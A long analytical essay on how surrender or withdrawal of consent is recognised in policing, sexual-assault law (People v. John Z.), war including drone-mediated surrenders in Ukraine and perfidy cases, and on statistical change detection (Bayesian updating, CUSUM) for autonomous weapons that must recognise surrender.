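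The lower courts considered only those two seconds. Under their "moment-of-threat" rule, the only question was whether Felix was in danger when he fired, and he plainly was, because he was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule, holding that courts must look at the totality of the circumstances and that this inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can make ambiguous behaviour look threatening, as the five-minute chase did in *Plumhoff*, or make it look innocent. A court could now consider that Felix stopped Barnes for unpaid tolls, and that Barnes had turned off the engine and opened the trunk when told to. It could also consider that Barnes had kept rummaging through papers after Felix told him to stop, and that Felix thought he smelled marijuana.

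*Barnes* does not allow officers to shoot someone because he was dangerous a minute earlier. The Court said that the situation at the moment of the shooting will often matter most, and it used earlier events only to interpret that situation. If a driver leads a reckless chase and then gets out with his hands up, the chase gives officers reason to be wary of him but does not justify shooting him.

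The Court left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him, although this may be the most important question about Felix's jump. Judge Higginbotham, who had reluctantly applied the moment-of-threat rule in the court below, would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered all the circumstances. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, stressed in a concurrence that an officer has no safe options when a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go and tracing the licence plate later might leave a dangerous person at large, and a chase can kill bystanders. Kavanaugh also thought that fleeing over a minor offence can suggest that the driver has something worse to hide. A suspect's flight can thus become evidence of danger, whereas a soldier's retreat is at worst neutral, because the enemy could attack him anyway.

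### *People v. John Z.*

Unlike in war, each person in a sexual encounter is protected by default, and the other needs consent to continue. Courts once disagreed about whether a person could withdraw that consent after intercourse had begun. In *People v. Vela* (1985), the California Court of Appeal held that consent at the moment of penetration prevented a rape conviction even if the man then continued by force, though he might be guilty of assault or battery. The court relied on earlier decisions in North Carolina and Maryland.

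This amounts to checking for consent only once. Maine's highest court pointed out in *State v. Robinson*, also from 1985, that such a rule would favour the more violent offender. A woman who briefly broke away would be protected if the man forced her again, but one whom he held too tightly to escape would not. *Clarifying the Issue of Consent* (Davis, 2005) discusses the case at length.

The Supreme Court of California's *People v. John Z* (2003) rejected *Vela*. It held that withdrawing consent "effectively nullifies any earlier consent", so a man who forcibly persists commits rape. By Davis's count, courts in six states had taken this view by 2005, and only Maryland and North Carolina still refused. Maryland's highest court changed its position in 2008, and North Carolina's legislature changed the law in 2019. Illinois had already passed a statute, quoted in Newman's *Stop it—NOW* (2019),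 that applies the rule to any sexual conduct that continues after someone withdraws consent.

The justices in *John Z.* agreed on the rule but not on whether it covered the facts. Laura T., who was 17, was at a party at the house of the defendant, another teenager. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that she had at first consented to intercourse with him. According to Brown, in *People v. John Z*, the one dissenting justice, Laura testified that she then said the following things:

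1. If he really cared about her he wouldn't be doing this, and if he wanted a relationship he should wait and "respect that I don't want to do this". He answered that he did care about her.
2. "I should be going now" and "I need to go home." He asked her to give him a minute.
3. Several minutes later, "I need to get home." He asked for some time.
4. "No. I have to go home." She said this more urgently, and was close to tears.

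The majority found that Laura had communicated her withdrawal in words and physically, and that "no reasonable person in defendant's position" would have believed she still consented. Quimbee's case summary, *In re John Z*, adds that she tried to pull away and he pulled her back.

Brown thought that Laura's movements were easy to misread and that all her statements were equivocal, so John could have heard what she said as "requests for reassurance or demands for speed". Laura agreed in court that she had never "officially" told him she didn't want to have sex. When the prosecutor asked why she had said she had to go home, she answered that she didn't want her mother to suspect anything. Brown also doubted that John had used force, because he had asked for more time without demanding it or threatening Laura. In California, a reasonable and honest mistake about consent is a defence to rape,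 and the prosecution has to disprove it.

"I need to go home" can mean several things, as Brown says, but it is much less ambiguous after "I don't want to do this", even though Laura had put those words in a conditional sentence. Someone who repeats a request three times, more urgently each time, also probably means it. John's replies show at least that he knew she wanted to leave soon. Brown could answer that people also say "give me a minute" when asked to hurry up. But even on that reading, Laura wanted the intercourse to end, and John could have settled whether she meant immediately by asking her. If she was also trying to pull away, the majority's argument is stronger than Brown's.

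Oddly, Brown's opinion reports Laura as saying she never told John "no", although by the same testimony her last request began with that word. People don't always remember their own signals as clearly as they gave them, or they may think only a formal refusal counts.

### How soon was soon enough?

John's lawyers argued that a man should have a "reasonable amount of time" to stop, because intercourse arouses a "primal urge" that he cannot switch off at once. The majority found no legal authority for this and said that California law does not let anyone continue, for any reason, once the other person has objected. It added that John had plenty of time to stop anyway. According to Davis, he stopped 60 to 90 seconds after Laura's last request.

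Measuring from the last request is generous to John. Quimbee puts the time from Laura's first objections at five to ten minutes.

Brown complained that the majority never said how soon would have been soon enough: "Ten seconds? Thirty? A minute?" The complaint is fair up to a point, because nobody can hear the words, understand them and move instantly. The natural standard would be to stop as soon as physically possible after a reasonable person would have understood, which is a matter of seconds. John's request for a minute was a different kind of delay, because he had already heard Laura and composed an answer when he made it.

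Colb (2003), in *Withdrawing Consent During Intercourse*, explains what is wrong with the argument about urges by comparing consent with a waiver. A defendant who chooses to testify at trial waives the right to refuse the prosecutor's questions, and cannot take the waiver back halfway through. That is fair because the jury has already heard the defendant's side, and the prosecutor now has an interest in challenging it. A person who consents to sex gives their partner no comparable interest in continuing, since the partner loses only something they had no right to without consent. Colb concludes that consent must be freely revocable to be freely given.

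### Unspoken withdrawal

The judges in *John Z.* all looked for a communicated withdrawal of consent. Philosophers disagree about whether the communication itself ends consent or is only evidence that consent has ended. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) defends the view that consent is a mental state, while Tom Dougherty's *Yes Means Yes* (2015) defends a behavioural view, which requires communication.

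Suppose a woman changes her mind during sex but says nothing, and her partner has no way of telling. On the mental state view, her consent has ended and her partner is continuing without it, though he is not to blame because he couldn't have known. On the behavioural view, he still has her consent until she says or does something to withdraw it.

The mental state view gives people the fullest control over their own bodies, but it means that nobody can ever be sure of having permission, since consent can end at any moment without any outward sign. It also implies that if someone says "stop" but is inwardly still willing, consent continues. A partner who ignores the word is then guilty of recklessness but hasn't acted without consent. That seems wrong to anyone who thinks that saying "stop" is itself an exercise of authority.

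The behavioural view handles a spoken "stop" well, but not cases where someone is too frightened to communicate. Davis quotes a criminal law textbook on rape victims who "freeze" and "become helpless from panic and numbing fear". If only communication can end consent, the consent of a person who freezes partway through still stands when they are least able to withdraw it. A defender of the view can reply that going rigid or falling silent may communicate something to an attentive partner, which will be true in many cases but probably not all.

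It is possible to keep the strengths of both views by requiring both conditions for consent:

consent = willing AND expressed AND not revoked

Consent then ends when any one of the three is removed. A silent change of mind ends it because the person is no longer willing, and a spoken "stop" ends it whatever the speaker privately wants. The formula makes consent harder to give than to take back, which is reasonable because wrongly believing that consent has ended usually leads to a pause, while wrongly believing that it continues can lead to a serious violation.

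A partner who could not have known that consent had been withdrawn still acts without consent, but the law need not punish them, just as an attacker who reasonably fails to see a surrender commits no crime. *John Z.* fits this view well enough, because the majority's test of what a reasonable person would have believed can be read as a test of when someone deserves punishment, not of when consent ends.

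What may be done to a person can change without any signal from them, and unconsciousness is the extreme case. In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that consent to sexual activity requires a conscious mind throughout, so nobody can agree in advance to what happens while they are unconscious. The majority's main reason was that people must be able to withdraw consent at any time, which an unconscious person cannot do.

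### Who has to be clear

In each of these settings, someone has to bear the risk that a signal is unclear, and the law doesn't always place that risk on the same person.

| Setting | What leaving does | Who bears the risk of an unclear signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | Nothing, unless the soldier also surrenders | The soldier |
| Self-defence | Restores the aggressor's right to self-defence, if communicated | The aggressor |
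| Policing | Removes the justification for deadly force if the danger has ended | Police before they start shooting, and mostly the suspect afterwards |
| Sex | Ends the permission | Divided: the person withdrawing should express it, and the partner should stop or ask when in doubt |

Part of the explanation is what soldiers and police were allowed to do before anything changed. An enemy soldier starts out as a lawful target, so he has to show that this has changed, whereas a suspect starts out protected, so the police need a reason to shoot him. Once they have one, his position becomes more like the soldier's, and *Plumhoff* accordingly refers to someone who has "clearly" given himself up.

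Who caused the danger also matters. The aggressor outside the bar frightened the stranger, so it would be unfair to make the stranger guess whether the attack is over. This reason is weaker in war, where a conscript may have done nothing to start the fighting. It doesn't apply to Laura, who had not put John in any danger, so a rule that required unmistakable words from her would need another justification.

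The risk of stopping to check supports the same conclusion. A soldier who pauses to find out whether an enemy is really giving up may die, and so may the victim of an assault or an officer facing a reckless driver. Somebody who pauses during sex to ask "do you want to stop?" risks almost nothing. People can reduce the doubt further by agreeing on a word beforehand, much as American rules prescribe opt-out words for automated calls, but they shouldn't need one, because asking risks so little.

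A criminal court has an extra reason to insist on clarity, because a wrong conviction is a serious harm. Brown worried that John's juvenile record would count as a "strike" and increase his sentence if an adult court later convicted him of a felony. That is a good reason to demand strong proof before punishing him, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to continue without asking Laura what she meant.

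## Agreed signals and false signals

Many of the hardest cases so far depended on a guess about intention. Commander Morral had to guess what two men meant by waving cloth, and the judges in *John Z.* argued over what "I need to go home" meant. It is easier to tell whether someone has given an agreed signal. If both sides know that raised hands at a certain crossroads at six in the morning mean surrender, the observer only has to check the hands, the place and the time.

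Someone may give an agreed signal without meaning it, and someone who wants to surrender may be unable to give it.

### Surrendering to a drone in Ukraine

Since September 2022 the Ukrainian government has run a project called I Want to Live for Russian soldiers who wish to surrender. According to Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*, the idea of using drones came from one unplanned surrender that happened to work. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, sets out the procedure that the General Staff published that December, and Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's post for Articles of War adds the drone's reply:

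1. The soldier contacts the project by telephone or through a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Once verified, he gets instructions and, if necessary, coordinates.
2. He goes to the place at the agreed time. Punctuality matters because a quadcopter can't stay in the air for long.
3. When he sees the drone, he keeps it in view and raises both hands.
4. The operator acknowledges this by moving the drone up and down.
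5. The drone flies off in a clear direction at walking speed, and the soldier follows it until he meets Ukrainian troops.
6. If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base, and the soldier stays where he is and waits for the next one.

Because of the first two steps, the operator expects a surrender before seeing anyone, so raised hands are much less ambiguous than they would be in a firefight. The soldier gets an answer when the drone nods, which the two men in the truck near Baghdad in 2007 never did. The soldier then follows the drone, which gives the operator continuing evidence that the soldier is still submitting. It is disputed whether the surrender takes legal effect when the soldier submits to the drone or only at the Ukrainian lines, but the procedure works the same way on either view.

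An agreement to surrender protects a soldier only from people who know about it, so it is weakest when the drone leaves. A Russian soldier waiting in a field for a second drone looks like any other to a Ukrainian unit that doesn't know about the agreement. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how the drone operator's unit would tell other friendly forces not to attack someone who has to take a roundabout route.

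The soldier's own side may also see the signal. United24 Media's *A Real Hero Is a Dead Hero* relays the project's report that Russian forces attack their own men as they surrender, with a thermal image of a Russian drone about to hit one of these men near Chasiv Yar. The report comes from one side in the war, but the danger is plausible wherever both armies have drones overhead.

### How often it happens

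Figures for the "I Want to Live" project vary so widely that they must be counts of different things. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte cite the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence for 1.2 million inquiries in roughly the first five months, while Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* gives 40,157. Far fewer soldiers have gone on to surrender, though the figure in Bashynskyi's *More than 300 Russian soldiers surrendered by calling the hotline* is now some years old.

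Ukraine has taken many more prisoners in total. ArmyInform's *On average, 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (2025) reports more than 10,000 since 2022. 24 Канал's *В 2026 году Украина ежемесячно берет в плен в среднем на 107* (2026) gives an official count in which Ukraine took 858 more prisoners than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026. Neither figure separates surrenders to drones from other captures, and surrenders to drones are probably a small share.

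Ukraine has its own reasons to honour the signal. It can exchange Russian prisoners for Ukrainian ones, and 24 Канал mentions cash bonuses for soldiers who capture Russians. An army that did not want prisoners would have less reason to send the second drone.

The reported cases are more varied than the official procedure:

- In July 2026, three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian positions, in an operation that took two days (24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reports it from the Ukrainian regiment's video).
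- In Kupiansk, one soldier contacted the project's chatbot, and Ukrainian troops captured him and two others, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk*.
- In a video that Kyiv Post could not verify, a Russian soldier throws pieces of metal at a drone before he raises his hands and walks towards Ukrainian lines.

The man who threw metal had tried to fight off the drone moments earlier, but the operator still accepted his surrender. That was right, because protection under Article 41 depends on what a person is doing now.

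Russian units say they do something similar. In *Дроны ВС РФ сбрасывают радиостанции желающим сдаться солдатам ВСУ* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, a platoon commander said his drones had dropped radios to Ukrainians who had already laid down their weapons, so that Russian troops could guide them in by voice. A radio works better than a nod because each side can ask the other what it means.

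A ground robot also helped Ukrainian troops take prisoners in the winter of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). The largest reported case is from that autumn, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that included landing armed robots over 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. CNN could not verify the claim (Kottasová and Vlasova, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, 2026). The video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, some of whom said they had run out of food and eaten bark and grass. It is stronger evidence that robots can help force a surrender than that anyone surrendered to one.

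In all these cases, as far as the reports show, people interpreted the signals. The machines carried the cameras, loudspeakers and guns.

### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers giving every military unit an electronic device that emits an internationally agreed "surrender signal" on an agreed frequency. Autonomous weapons would not attack anyone whose device was on. A weapon could detect this signal even if it couldn't distinguish a man raising his hands in surrender from one reaching for a branch.

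He finds the idea plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, where it would also make surrender to human forces easier. He finds it less plausible for every infantry soldier in the world, and calls it "wildly implausible" for militias and insurgents. Beacons might therefore work only in wars between regular armies.

Sparrow's second objection is more important. Beacons would solve the recognition problem only if they became the sole way to surrender to an autonomous weapon. If raised hands still counted, the weapon would still have to recognize them. But if they didn't count, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to the weapon.

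Sparrow leaves open whether a weapon that recognizes only surrender beacons would be acceptable. An army that deploys a weapon which ignores obvious attempts to surrender comes close to ordering that no quarter be given. One could argue that designers have done enough if the weapon recognizes beacons and states agree to carry them, since no policy can guarantee that every attempt succeeds. But that argument seems weak, because the unavoidable failures happen when smoke or darkness hides a signal, whereas a beacon-only weapon would fail even in broad daylight, by deliberate design.

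A beacon could be useful without being the only way to surrender. A weapon could hold fire when it detects an active beacon and treat a missing beacon as no evidence either way. Soldiers with beacons would be safer, and the others would be no worse off. In practice, though, commanders might start to take a missing beacon as a sign that someone is still fighting, especially if most of the enemy carried one.

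Beacons are also easy to fake, a weakness Sparrow doesn't discuss. A soldier who stands up with empty hands gives up his cover and his rifle for as long as he stands there, but he could press a button from behind a machine gun. A beacon would therefore work best alongside some visible act, and it would be wise to assume that the enemy will try to jam it.

### When only the agreed form counts

Companies that send automated texts face a similar choice between one fixed signal and many. In *Viggiano v. Kohl's* (2017), a customer had answered a store's marketing texts with whole sentences that any person would have understood as asking it to stop. The store's terms had told customers to reply with one of a few words, such as "stop". A federal court in New Jersey dismissed her claim because it did not think her method was a reasonable way to withdraw consent.

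The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates such calls and texts in the United States, adopted a rule in 2024 that takes the opposite approach. It has three levels:

| How the person withdraws consent | How the caller must treat it |
| --- | --- |
| Replies "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe", or uses the caller's own opt-out key, website or number | As definitely withdrawn |
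| Replies to a text in other words | As withdrawn, if a reasonable person would understand the reply that way |
| Uses another route, such as a voicemail or an email | As presumably withdrawn, unless the caller can show that the method was unreasonable in the circumstances |

The rule also forbids callers from designating an exclusive way to opt out. The listed words are certain to count as an opt-out, but people still have the right to stop the messages using different words. A simple program can recognize the listed words by matching text, but recognizing other requests requires some understanding of language.

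When a person asks for messages to stop, the caller may send one text to ask which messages they mean. If the person doesn't reply, the caller must treat the request as covering all of them. Treating silence this way is sensible when the person has already said they want messages to stop. The caller has up to ten business days to comply, which would be far too long in a conversation or a battle.

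Most of the rule took effect in April 2025. Under one remaining part, a "stop" sent in reply to one kind of message would also end consent to unrelated messages from the same caller. The FCC has postponed that part twice, most recently in January 2026, when it moved the date to 31 January 2027. In October 2025 the FCC also asked for comments on whether to let callers designate an exclusive way to opt out after all. Businesses complain that some people avoid the listed words so that they can sue. That may happen, but a company can protect itself by reading the replies it receives, and an exclusive list would bring back the result in *Viggiano*.

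Ukraine's instructions to Russian soldiers follow the same pattern as the FCC's rule. I Want to Live's *About the project* recommends using the chatbot. It tells soldiers who cannot make contact beforehand to go to the nearest Ukrainian position, discard their weapons, raise their hands, hold a white cloth if possible, and shout that they surrender. Ukrainian forces have also honoured a signal that no instructions mention, a handwritten plea. According to United24 Media's *Please Take Me Prisoner*, a drone team near Lyman, in the Kharkiv region, found a soldier with such a plea and explained to him how to surrender safely.

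Even official-looking surrender instructions can disagree. Dovidka.info's *How a Russian Soldier Can Surrender* tells Ukrainians whom Russia has conscripted in occupied territory to remove the magazine from their weapon and hang it over the left shoulder with the barrel pointing down. I Want to Live tells soldiers to throw the weapon away. A detector that required a person to be unarmed would miss somebody following Dovidka.info's advice.

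### Perfidy and ruses

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious only if the fighter intends from the start to betray the enemy's trust in a legal protection, as when soldiers raise their hands in surrender in order to shoot whoever comes to take them prisoner.

The same article allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A ruse can be as deadly and as dishonest as a fake surrender. But an army that paints plywood to look like tanks misleads the enemy about where its tanks are, while an army that fakes a surrender misleads him about whether he is allowed to shoot. Either trick will make the enemy more suspicious next time. Being suspicious of tanks violates no one's rights, but being suspicious of people with their hands up endangers those who really are surrendering.

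The ban on faking surrender protects genuine surrenders. Sparrow describes perfidy as exploiting the laws of war in a way that, if it became common, would make it unreasonable to expect the enemy to keep to them. A soldier who fakes surrender benefits once, but the harm falls on other soldiers, mostly from his own army, who later try to surrender in earnest. Both sides therefore have strong reasons to punish fake surrenders.

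Some behaviour that looks like cheating is not perfidy. Sparrow considers troops who stop firing whenever an autonomous weapon comes within range, hoping that it will ignore them. They have not surrendered, but the tactic is lawful because they have not led the enemy to believe that the law protects them. A prisoner who surrenders sincerely and grabs a rifle an hour later loses his protection, but his surrender was not perfidy because he had no plan to betray anyone when he put his hands up.

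Article 37 covers killing, injuring and capturing an adversary, so a soldier who fakes surrender only to destroy an unmanned robot, or to make a drone fly away, may not breach it. Sparrow calls it "unethical and illegal" to fake a surrender to an autonomous weapon and resume fighting once it has left. He is surely right that this does the same damage to trust, but the treaty text less clearly supports calling it illegal when nobody is hurt. If the soldiers who faked surrender later kill someone, a prosecutor would still have to connect the death to the fake surrender.

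### Khafji, 1991

On 29 January 1991 Iraqi forces crossed from Kuwait into Saudi Arabia and occupied the town of Khafji. Iraqi tanks approached with their turrets turned backwards and swung their guns forward when the fighting began. News reports suggested that the Iraqis had faked a surrender.

The US Defense Department rejected this in its 1992 report to Congress, although it had a strong motive to accuse Iraq of treachery, because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognized sign of surrender. A gun that points backwards does look less hostile, and the report suggested that confusion may have arisen because Coalition troops were on the defensive and were supposed to fire only at forces that had shown hostile intent or committed a hostile act.

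Sparrow, by contrast, lists reversing the turret as one of the ways tank crews typically surrender. The two positions are compatible, because in his description the crew also open the hatches and place themselves on top of the tank or beside it. The Iraqi crews reportedly only reversed their turrets. Tanks also travel with their guns to the rear for reasons unrelated to surrender, and a crew can turn the turret back in seconds. Men standing on the hull can't fire the main gun, so standing there is much better evidence that they have stopped fighting.

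If the Iraqis knew that the Saudis or Americans would take reversed turrets as surrender and relied on that to get close, it was perfidy. If they only hoped to look like tanks on the move, it was a ruse or no deception at all. Public sources don't seem to settle which it was. A detector that had learned "reversed turret means surrender" would have held its fire as the tanks approached to attack, while one that looked for all three parts would not have.

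The Defense Department's report does describe two other incidents as perfidy. In one, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons, and when a Saudi patrol advanced to accept their surrender, Iraqis hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. In the other, an Iraqi officer approached with his hands up, drew a concealed pistol at close range, fired and was killed. The officer's act was clearly perfidy. The ambush probably was too, but as at Goose Green, it depends on whether the men with the flag knew about the men in the buildings.

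### Would the enemy exploit a machine that always stops?

Sparrow thinks that an autonomous weapon unable to recognize perfidy would be extremely easy to fool. The argument runs as follows:

1. The weapon holds its fire whenever it detects the signs of surrender.
2. The enemy learns this.
3. Enemy troops make the signs whenever the weapon has them at its mercy.
4. When it moves on, they pick up their rifles and carry on fighting.
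5. The weapon is therefore useless against them, or else its owners program it to discount the signs and it kills people who mean them.

A human platoon could learn from the first false surrender. Sparrow thinks a machine might manage the easier part of this, which is noticing that a unit started shooting immediately after "surrendering". But the machine would have to be very confident that the first surrender was a deliberate fake, and that the second has the same motive, before attacking the unit when it raises its hands again, and people find that difficult to judge too.

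Sparrow himself suggests one reply, which is to record everything. If the weapon transmits video, people can identify the perfidy later and prosecute it. He points out that this fails if the weapon has no connection at the time and the enemy then destroys it. Prosecution also requires catching the culprits, which may take years, so recording is a fairly weak deterrent during a war. It is still worth doing, because the same video would show whether the machine had ignored people who surrendered sincerely.

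Keeping watch is a better answer, because the trick in step 4 works only if the weapon leaves. Troops who have to stand in the open with empty hands for as long as a drone is overhead are not shooting at anybody, and if one of them reaches for a rifle, he loses his protection at once. Sparrow similarly argues that a weapon that attacks only people who are firing would have real military value if it could silence enemy troops just by loitering nearby. But limited endurance may force a small drone to leave within half an hour, so its owners would need to send a replacement, as in Ukraine's procedure, or bring in troops to collect the prisoners.

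The argument also conflates the decision to stop shooting with the decision to trust the person enough to approach. The British lieutenant at Goose Green died because he walked forward, and members of the Saudi patrol probably came under fire for the same reason. Holding fire does not require anyone to approach. A machine can stop attacking, stay at a distance and tell the enemy to come to it, and if the surrender is a trick, its owners lose a machine. A human soldier who makes the same mistake may lose his life, which is the main reason the law gives him some latitude when he is in doubt.

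These replies don't cover every case. If a weapon defending a convoy holds its fire because of a fake surrender, each second of delay may get people in the convoy killed. A fast missile cannot wait and watch. A machine operating alone far behind enemy lines may have nobody to send for. In such cases the exploitation argument is strong, but it supports limiting where armies use such machines more than it supports letting them ignore raised hands.

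Faking surrender is also less attractive than it may seem, because soldiers have to leave cover in front of a weapon that may not recognize the signal, possibly in view of their own side. Novinky's *V ukrajinském zajetí je 20 ruských vojáků, kteří se vzdali už podruhé* (2026) reports that Ukraine was holding 20 Russians who had surrendered for a second time, so surrender evidently does not always take a soldier out of the war for good. But these are a small fraction of the more than 10,000 Russians captured, and returning to the front after captivity is not the same as faking a surrender. Ukraine continued to invite surrenders, and in the summer of 2026 it released a new animated guide to surrendering to a drone (Noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026)).

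### Makiivka, 2022

In November 2022, videos appeared online from Makiivka, a village in the Luhansk region that Ukrainian forces were retaking. They show Russian soldiers coming out of an outbuilding one after another with their hands up and lying face down in a yard, while Ukrainian soldiers point weapons at them. Another man then comes out and appears to open fire on the Ukrainians. The ground video breaks off. Later drone footage shows the bodies of about a dozen Russians, most lying roughly where they had lain down.

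Russia called this the deliberate murder of prisoners. Ukraine's human rights commissioner said the Russians had staged the surrender in order to attack, and that returning fire on them was not a war crime. Ukrainian prosecutors opened an investigation into perfidy. The UN human rights office found the videos very probably authentic and called for a full investigation. None of the public footage shows how the men on the ground died.

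Two facts would help to settle the matter, whether those men knew what the gunman was going to do and when they were shot.

| | Hit while the Ukrainians were firing at the gunman | Shot after the gunman was no longer a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They knew nothing of his plan | Probably a lawful accident, if the Ukrainians were aiming at him and took what care they could | Unlawful killing |
| They were part of the plan | Arguably lawful, since their surrender was a fake | Still unlawful, if they were lying under guard and doing nothing hostile |

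The gunman was a lawful target in every version. He may not have committed perfidy, because someone who never signalled surrender and only refused to join the others has not faked anything. It would be different if he deliberately used their surrender as cover.

The timing of the shots matters more than whether the men had plotted a fake surrender. Even men who had joined in one would be protected again once they were helpless and abstaining from any hostile act, just as a prisoner who grabs a rifle regains his protection when he drops it. The Ukrainians' best defence is that they had just come under fire at very close range, might not have searched the men in front of them, and could reasonably have feared that one of them would join in. That could excuse a burst of fire in the first moments, particularly if someone on the ground moved, but not shots fired into motionless men after the danger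 had passed.

One person who fakes surrender therefore cannot forfeit a group's protection. Article 41 protects "a person", and the proviso about hostile acts applies only to that person's own acts. The gunman's comrades don't lose their status because of his decision, just as soldiers in one trench can't surrender on behalf of those in the next. The Third Geneva Convention also forbids reprisals against prisoners of war, so captors may not punish the rest for what he did.

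His shots can still give the captors reason to suspect the others. The captors may order everyone to lie still, search them again and treat a sudden movement as more threatening than before. A program could raise its estimate that each of the others is also faking, but it would need separate evidence about each man before treating him as a target. If it kept a single status for the whole group, it would treat everyone in the yard as a target because one man fired.

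## Detecting a change of status over time

A program has to infer whether a man lying in a yard has given up or is waiting for a chance to shoot. A camera can record raised hands, a dropped rifle or a blank wall, but it can't measure his status directly. Statisticians would call that status a hidden state. It may change at each step (a video frame, a second or a message), and each step gives the program little or no new evidence about it.

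The mathematics for detecting a change over time is much older than today's AI. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to quality control, where an inspector takes a series of measurements to find out as soon as possible when something has gone wrong.

### Updating the probability

Let *p* be the probability that a person is protected. At each step the program first allows for the chance *s* that an unprotected person has become protected since the last step:

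new *p* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

It then looks. Suppose a signal appears in a fraction *a* of the cases where the person is protected and a fraction *b* of the cases where they are not. If the program sees the signal, Bayes' rule gives

*p* after the signal = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The program should then apply the decision rule for classifiers at every step, holding back whenever *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a miss. Elkan (2001), who analysed such decisions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that changing the balance of examples in the training data has little effect on some standard classifiers. Adjusting the threshold is therefore probably better than adding extra surrenders to the training data.

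Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Before the program looks, there is a 2% chance that a soldier has surrendered. Raised hands are visible in 70% of surrenders and in 1% of other cases. A miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048. The program sees raised hands:

*p* = (0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.59

The system holds fire, although there is a 41% chance that the soldier has not surrendered. If the enemy starts to fake surrenders, so that raised hands appear in 10% of other cases, the probability of surrender drops to 0.125. Seven out of eight such sightings are then false, but the probability is still well above the threshold for holding fire. At this cost ratio, raised hands would have to appear in about 29% of other cases before a single sighting was no longer enough.

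The result depends just as much on the assumption that 2% of people are protected. If only one person in 5,000 were protected, the same sighting (at 1% faking) would mean a 1.4% probability that the person is protected. The same problem makes rare crises among chatbot users very hard to detect.

### Permission that runs out

Suppose smoke hides the soldier before he has given any signal. The program gets no new information about him, but he may still surrender, so *p* keeps rising. If the chance of surrender is 1% per step, *p* goes from 0.020 to 0.030, 0.040 and then 0.049. After three steps *p* has passed the threshold, and the program is no longer permitted to fire, even though it has detected no sign of surrender.

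Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the same effect in general terms. When observations carry almost no information, the prior alone raises the probability that a change has happened.

A fresh look restores the permission if it shows the soldier clearly and his hands are not up. After a series of such looks, *p* in this example settles at about 0.4%, and the permission would then last through four steps without a view and lapse on the fifth. How many seconds that takes depends on how often people surrender. Soldiers under heavy bombardment, or hearing loudspeaker instructions on how to surrender, are more likely to do so in any given second, so permission to attack them should lapse sooner.

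This is stricter than the law, which lets an army shell a trench it cannot see into. The lapse follows from the decision to count a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm. The lapse is easiest to defend when the system could have looked again and didn't, because the law also requires an attacker to make feasible checks.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The Bayesian update needs a value for *s*, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the chance that a particular soldier will surrender in the next second. A method that E. S. Page published in 1954, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), doesn't need one. The program keeps a running score:

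score = max(0, previous score + log(*a* / *b*))

Here *a* is the probability of the program's latest observation if the person is protected, *b* is the probability of that observation if the person is not, and the logarithm is natural. The score rises with evidence of surrender and falls with evidence against it. When the score reaches a chosen level, the program raises an alarm, meaning that it treats the person as protected.

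The zero in the formula stops the score from going negative, so a soldier's earlier fighting doesn't count against his surrender. Without it, a soldier who had fought for 100 steps would have a score of about −110 (at 10% faking) and would then have to show his hands 59 times to reach an alarm level of 4.

With an alarm level of 4 and a faking rate of 1%, one sighting of raised hands is enough to trigger the alarm, because it adds log(70), or 4.25, to the score. At a faking rate of 10%, a sighting adds only log(7), or 1.95. Two in a row bring the score to 3.89, just short of the alarm level, so the program needs three in a row. A look that doesn't show raised hands subtracts about 1.1.

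A lower alarm level would speed this up but cause more false alarms. For the invented soldier at 10% faking, and assuming that each look is independent of the others, the averages work out as follows:

| Alarm level | Looks before a false alarm | Looks needed to detect a surrender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 3 | About 100 | 3.4 |
| 4 | About 380 | 4.7 |

As the alarm level is raised, the average time between false alarms grows much faster than the delay in detecting a real change. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates this with a coin whose bias changes slightly, and gives the average time to a false alarm as roughly *e* to the power of the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion to the level. The more the evidence differs before and after the change, the shorter the delay at any given rate of false alarms.

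Veeravalli and Banerjee report that if the observations are independent and the program knows *a* and *b* exactly, no method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. But with CUSUM, unlike with the Bayesian update, permission to attack never lapses while smoke hides the soldier, because *a* equals *b* and the score does not change. A designer who uses CUSUM would have to add a time limit.

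### How quickly real detectors react

When a detection delay is counted in samples, its actual length depends on how often samples are taken. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example with a delay of 60 samples, which is two months at one sample per day but one second at 60 samples per second. In the same example, trying to react sooner would have caused a false alarm at sample 112.

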